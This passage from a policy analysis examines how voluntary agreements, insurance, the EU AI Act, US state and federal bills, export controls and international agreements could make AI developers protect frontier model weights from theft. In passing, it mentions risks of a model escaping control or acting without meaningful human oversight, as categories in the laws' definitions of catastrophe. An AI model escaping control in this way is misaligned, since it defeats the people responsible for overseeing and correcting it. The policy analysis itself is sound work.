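Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A standards body could instead assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

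### Members that join for reputation

Companies have good reason to look careful, as 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A company gets favourable attention when it signs an agreement, usually long before anyone can tell whether it has complied. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised them.

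The promises that companies made at and after the Seoul summit carried no penalty, and by December 2025 eight of the 20 companies had still not published the safety framework they had promised. A missing document is easier to notice than weak security inside a data centre. If companies can fail to publish one without much consequence, a company is unlikely to lose its reputation over weak security before a theft.

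Expulsion, the obvious penalty, can make theft more likely. If the Forum expelled its least secure member and stopped sending it warnings, that member would become even easier to steal from. The Forum would do better to keep sharing warnings with every developer and take away something else, such as a published certificate that customers value.

### Insurance and customers

An insurer could inspect companies before setting a price and charge less to those with better security. This would check whether companies meet a standard and give them a financial reason to do so. However, an insurer cares only about losses it may have to pay for.

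In the earlier example, a theft costs the company 10 and everyone else 90, and security costing 5 cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 3%. An insurer that covers only the company's own loss expects to pay 3 without the security and 0.3 with it. It can therefore cut the premium by only about 2.7, which gives the company no financial reason to spend 5. If the company also had to compensate everyone else, the insurer could cut the premium by up to 27, but that would require strong liability rules.

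Insurers would also struggle to set a price because there is no record of confirmed thefts of closed frontier weights to base a risk estimate on. A flaw in a product that several developers use could lead to many claims at once, which makes such policies risky to sell.

Large customers can apply pressure more directly by refusing to buy from a developer below a certain security level. A government that bought AI from several companies could make the same demand of all of them, so none would lose its business to a less secure competitor. But customers have the most influence over the service they buy. A developer could meet their requirements on the servers that handle their data and keep a more powerful research model on other systems with weaker protection. To protect the models that DeepMind worries about most, a customer would have to set security requirements that also apply to models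 it can't use and may not know about.

### Help from governments

Background checks are one of the weakest parts of a purely private standard. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five groups by access, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for those who can do more damage. They call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearances. If it is not enough, developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for exchanging information with the government, or new legal powers.

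Intelligence agencies can also tell developers which foreign groups are trying to steal from them and what methods those groups use. A private company might discover such a campaign only after it had succeeded. This help is most useful if every developer gets it, for the same reason that cutting off the Forum's least secure member would be unwise.

A government could reserve other forms of help, such as staff vetting or access to secure buildings, for developers that adopt a common standard and let an auditor check their compliance. This would give developers a reason to follow a voluntary standard without the threat of a fine. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, help worth more than 1 to each developer that adopted high security would work as well as a penalty of the same size.

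## Security standards required by law

A law can bind every developer in a country, including those that would turn down a voluntary standard even if the government offered help adopting it. How well the law protects against theft depends on whether it sets a minimum level of weight security for every company it covers or only requires each company to publish a security policy and follow it.

### Minimum levels and published policies

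Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models. Three promise security level 4, the fourth promises level 2, and all of them keep their promises. A law that only makes companies follow their own policies would allow this, even though a thief could still steal the fourth developer's model. If the law instead required level 4 for such models, the fourth developer would have to raise its security or pay a penalty.

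In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, any penalty larger than 1 made high security the better choice. A law that enforces published policies also carries a penalty, but a developer can avoid it by promising less. Such a law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises level 4 and reaches only level 3 risks a fine, while a less secure company that promises level 2 and reaches it does not.

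These laws are more useful in an assurance game, because a promise is more credible when a company can be fined for breaking it than when it appears only in a blog post. The promise still has to be specific and lasting enough for competitors to rely on.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

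The EU's requirement of "adequate" security sets a minimum, because a provider can't satisfy it by publishing a weak policy and following it. It also applies to foreign companies that put the models it covers on the European market. But "adequate" doesn't specify which attackers a company must defend against or how much security it needs, so two companies can interpret it differently until the European Commission or a court decides what it means. The Commission enforces the requirement through its AI Office and has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

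The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory chooses a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects. This roughly matches the attackers RAND's level 3 is meant to stop. The code doesn't name foreign intelligence agencies, so they count only if a signatory expects them. A company with a model that can automate AI research could hardly claim not to expect them, but the code initially leaves that judgment to the company.

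METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might apply the code. Its measures include encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. For models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, METR suggests, as an example, reaching RAND's security level 3 before the developer builds the model. The code does not require that level.

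METR's version exempts a model from the security measures if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. This exemption is much narrower than Google's comparison rule. A company can't excuse weak security by pointing to a competitor that guards a similar closed model badly, so weak protection can't spread from one closed developer to the next.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, states have acted before Congress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. The bill's provision on weight security applies only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the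 previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes ten aspects of how it handles catastrophic risk. One is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against people inside and outside the company. The law sets no minimum for those practices, so a company could describe level 2 security for a model that automates AI research and still comply fully.

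New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the core requirements in all three states are substantially the same and include a description of how the company protects its weights.

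The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Illinois passed as SB 315, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027, but does not require the framework or an annual independent audit until 2028.

| Law | Who must protect weights | Duty | Enforcement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
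| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a policy and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a policy and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Publish a policy, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

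The American fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a tenth of what RAND expects its fourth class of attackers to spend on a single operation. A company that broke several promises could pay more than one fine, and the embarrassment might hurt more than the fines. But no developer would adopt level 4 security, which hampers research, just to avoid such a penalty.

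A company can also change its promise. In California and Illinois, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A competitor relying on the old promise might therefore learn of the change only after it takes effect.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor may see the unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

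The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This addresses a weakness in the other state laws. Brundage (2026) and his co-authors point out that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A competitor in Illinois will at least learn whether an independent expert found that a company kept its promises. But developers can redact details that would endanger their security, so the public report may not show how strong the defences are. An auditor could also give a clean report to a company that follows a weak policy.

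### Thefts and copies that the state laws miss

California and Illinois require developers to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death, bodily injury, or harm large enough to count as a catastrophe. An intelligence agency could copy a model and quietly use it to speed up its own research without causing any harm that must be reported. The victim's competitors would then get no official warning that somebody had found a way in. A duty to report every confirmed theft confidentially to one agency would help other developers without revealing anything to the public.

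Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Neither law lists faster AI research, although it could lead to any of these. A company can therefore write its thresholds without mentioning models that could speed up AI research, for which DeepMind recommends the most security.

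The laws also apply only to developers that train frontier models, so a cloud company that stores another developer's weights but trains no frontier models itself has no duty under them. In its October 2026 proposals, OpenAI asks governments to require the companies that host and run AI models to secure their systems too.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in applying its law could influence rules elsewhere. The state could usefully treat a developer's framework as incomplete if it describes weight security only vaguely. The law requires the framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry practices. If the standards agency NIST published a standard for weight security, developers would have to explain how they handled it, even if they did not adopt it.

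### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic supported transparency laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks they are enough. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that measures such as transparency legislation and chip export controls had "felt like all that was possible". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for several risks, including automated AI research.

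The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has a specific passage on security. Frontier developers should:

- protect their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders
- describe their security programme publicly in general terms
- give a designated government agency the details on request
- report distillation attacks to that agency
- test their own defences regularly

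The passage mentions well-resourced state attackers but doesn't set a security level that companies must reach. Its most useful feature is the agency, because it could see the details of every developer's security and identify the weakest, which no competitor can do. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. Evaluators would be rated and assigned to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

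In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, though an auditor or embedded evaluator could examine it. The outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which is far too little time to build level 4 security.

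The speed limits might indirectly make a security standard easier to sustain, even if they did not cover theft. In the earlier example of a race, a developer that adopted high security alone lost 5 to its competitor, so each company preferred not to adopt it even if it was sure the other would. If a speed limit that bound both companies reduced that transfer from 5 to 2, both would again prefer high security as long as each trusted the other to adopt it.

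### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named author, comes much closer to a common minimum. Under it, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. They would publish the levels and an implementation plan within six months. The proposal models this system on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

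Federal examiners would work inside companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. This addresses the problem of four developers having different policies, because two companies with equally hazardous models would have to meet the same requirements, and neither could avoid them by promising less.

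The proposal doesn't yet specify which attackers a company would have to stop at each hazard level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the agencies would have to decide whether automated AI research belongs under loss of control or needs its own category. The proposal also sets no fine for a company that fails an examination. The civil liability it describes applies to defence AI suppliers that conceal serious risks, ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems.

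The proposal's examiners would have an advantage over the auditors in Illinois because they would work for the government, not for the company they inspect. They could also compare several developers directly. But like any auditor of the whole industry, they would be a target for spies, so they would need security as good as the companies'.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in who writes the rules:

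- Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use as well as before release.
- Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
- Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would also test models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

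Hashim and colleagues compare the bills but mention no minimum level of weight security in any of them. The SAFE AI Act seems the most suitable place for one, because it already relies on government standards and covers models that a company uses only internally. A licence to release a model would come too late to prevent theft unless the regulator also required strong security during training.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Under such a ban, no company could legally use a model at DeepMind's automation threshold to do that research. But a model capable of it could still exist, and someone abroad who stole it would not follow the ban.

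Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its standards would apply from about July 2028, more than a year after the earliest date Anthropic expects to cross its automated research threshold. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but an order to stop using a model doesn't protect its weights.

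An earlier Senate draft would have introduced a duty of care, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts often consider industry norms when deciding what is reasonable. If every developer had level 2 security, a company could argue that level 2 was reasonable, much as Google's comparison rule allows. A clear statutory minimum would remove that argument.

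### Export controls and government purchasing

Governments can also forbid companies to export weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. Mills reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, so the letter was not a response to poor protection against theft.

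Export controls stop a company from handing weights to a foreign customer, but they don't stop theft. They can still encourage some security measures, because a company that must not give foreign persons access to a file has a legal reason to know who can open it and where every copy is. But a letter imposing controls on one developer doesn't apply to a competitor with a similar model. To work as an industry-wide standard, the control would have to cover every model with a given capability and state how the holder must protect the weights.

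Government purchasing has a similar weakness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes requiring defence contractors to disclose known risks and significant security incidents, and holding AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to strict safety and reliability standards. A developer that sold only to businesses would not have to comply. A contract might also cover only the model that the military buys, and not a stronger one that the company uses for research.

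The government could use its own resources to find out what a minimum would cost. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of national security proposals, recommends a small pilot project to measure the feasibility and cost of running models under advanced security. The pilot could give lawmakers some of the cost figures still missing for levels 3 and 4. *After Mythos* also recommends that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to data centres and other sites that hold frontier weights.

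### Smaller developers and conflicting rules

Requiring level 4 security could ruin a small company that can't afford a hundred extra security staff or isolated data centres. Lawmakers have mostly answered this objection by exempting small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act as varying duties by developer size. Anthropic similarly recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work.

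A revenue exemption is poorly suited to a weakest-link problem. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a model above California's threshold and not have to describe its weight security. If its model were as capable as Google's, thieves would have an easier target. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

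It would be better to exempt companies whose models are not dangerous, whatever their revenue. A small developer of medical or translation software would then not have to meet the standards, but one with a model that could automate AI research would have to protect it. If that company couldn't afford the protection, it could rent space in a secure facility, or the government could pay part of the cost. Some companies might still have to give up such a model, which seems reasonable if a thief could do great damage with it.

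Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is expensive, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a single federal law that overrides them. So far, the states' rules on weight security differ only modestly. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. If states set different minimum security levels, a company could meet them all by building one system that satisfied the strictest.

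A federal law could weaken security requirements if it overrode state rules without setting its own minimum. The September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's June proposal would let Congress override state law only if the federal system were at least as strict.

### Rules that age

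A law that lists particular security measures may soon be out of date. Google avoids RAND's concrete lists for the same reason. A statute would be harder to change than a company policy, and a developer could comply with every item on the list while an attacker used a method that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote the law.

Lawmakers could instead specify in law which attackers companies must protect against and let an agency set the measures. For example, a statute could require protection against leading state hacking groups for any model that can automate AI research. NIST could then publish the measures it considered sufficient and revise them each year. A company could use other measures if it persuaded an examiner that they worked equally well. The goal would stay the same as the technology changed, but examiners would need enough skill to judge whether a system could withstand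 an attack by a state.

The capability thresholds can also become outdated. A company can easily count the computing operations used in training, even before training begins. But if better methods keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about a third of that after a year and an eighth after two. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it covers now.

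### Regulatory capture

Large companies can shape regulation to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich developer that already has good security could gain from a rule that its competitors can't afford to follow.

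Others worry that the industry will write rules that are too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought a draft bill by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further than Congress.

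For weight security, rules that are too weak seem a greater danger than rules that shut out small companies. A level 4 requirement for models that automate AI research would at first affect only a few very large companies, so it could hardly keep small ones out of the ordinary AI market. The large companies would have a strong interest in a loose definition of the threshold or a standard based on what the industry already does. They would find it harder to influence an agency that publishes its reasons and employs its own security experts than one that relies on their advice.

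### Foreign developers

American law can't force a laboratory in Beijing to guard a model that it trains and keeps in China. American security standards also wouldn't affect a model that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Anthropic warns in a paper on open-weight models that such a model may be the most dangerous.

This objection is stronger against limits on what American companies may build than against rules to prevent theft, because the models most worth stealing are still American. The more serious concern is that security requirements would slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

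Suppose again that level 4 slows American developers by five weeks a year, and that Chinese developers are about 30 weeks behind. In the earlier example with four developers, high security at all of them cuts the chance of at least one theft in a year from 76% to 11%. If a theft wiped out the whole lead, the expected loss would fall from about 23 weeks to about three. The United States would save about 20 weeks of its lead and lose five to slower progress. Even if a theft wiped out only half the lead, high security would save about twice as many weeks as it lost.

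The result depends on the starting risk. If each developer had only a 3% chance of losing its model and high security cut this to 0.3%, the expected saving would be about three weeks, less than the five weeks lost to the added security. The national-competition argument for a strict minimum therefore depends on evidence that theft is likely, which is still limited.

### International agreement

Even good national laws can leave gaps between countries. A developer could keep its most valuable research model in a country with weak security rules, or rent computing power from a host there. Anthropic's policy recommends that governments harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

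They would start from very different positions. The EU has large fines but no defined security level, while American states make companies describe their own security levels. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including a lack of legal powers to gain access to models, of controls on training and internal use, and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

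Contact with China is more limited. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both governments would have reason to warn each other if a criminal group stole a dangerous model, but the hotline would help little if one of them had ordered the theft.

An international agreement on weight security would first need a list of places that hold the weights. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but a copy of a model fits on a few storage drives. Inspectors could confirm that a company protected the copies it had declared, but they could not prove that no others existed. Theft of weights is also harder to detect than theft of nuclear material, because copying leaves the original untouched, while an inspector can weigh nuclear material to find out whether any is missing.

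Governments have found it difficult to inspect security across borders, even for nuclear material. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, each country is responsible for guarding its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to review a country's protection only if the country invites them. Its compulsory inspections mainly check that governments have not diverted material to weapons. A treaty on model weights could divide responsibility in the same way, so that each government enforces a common minimum at home and invites outside reviewers if it wishes.

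Allies could go further by recognising each other's examinations. If American examiners certified that a company could withstand leading state hackers, the EU could accept the certificate as evidence of "adequate" cybersecurity. European officials would need to know how the Americans reached their result, and might observe some examinations, but they would not need full details of the company's defences. The company would also not have to give the same secrets to several governments.

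Rivals would have to rely on narrower evidence. Chips that can prove which software they are running might let a foreign inspector confirm that a data centre uses approved security controls. But the inspector has to trust whoever made the chip and holds its cryptographic keys. Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia's hardware, and American officials Huawei's. The two countries could jointly develop a separate verification device whose design both could examine, but that would probably take years.

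Until then, China and the United States could each pass a law requiring the same minimum security and publish how they enforce it. Foreign governments could read the laws and see what fines companies had paid, if any. They would still not know how well any particular model was protected, so neither country could safely weaken its own defences in return.
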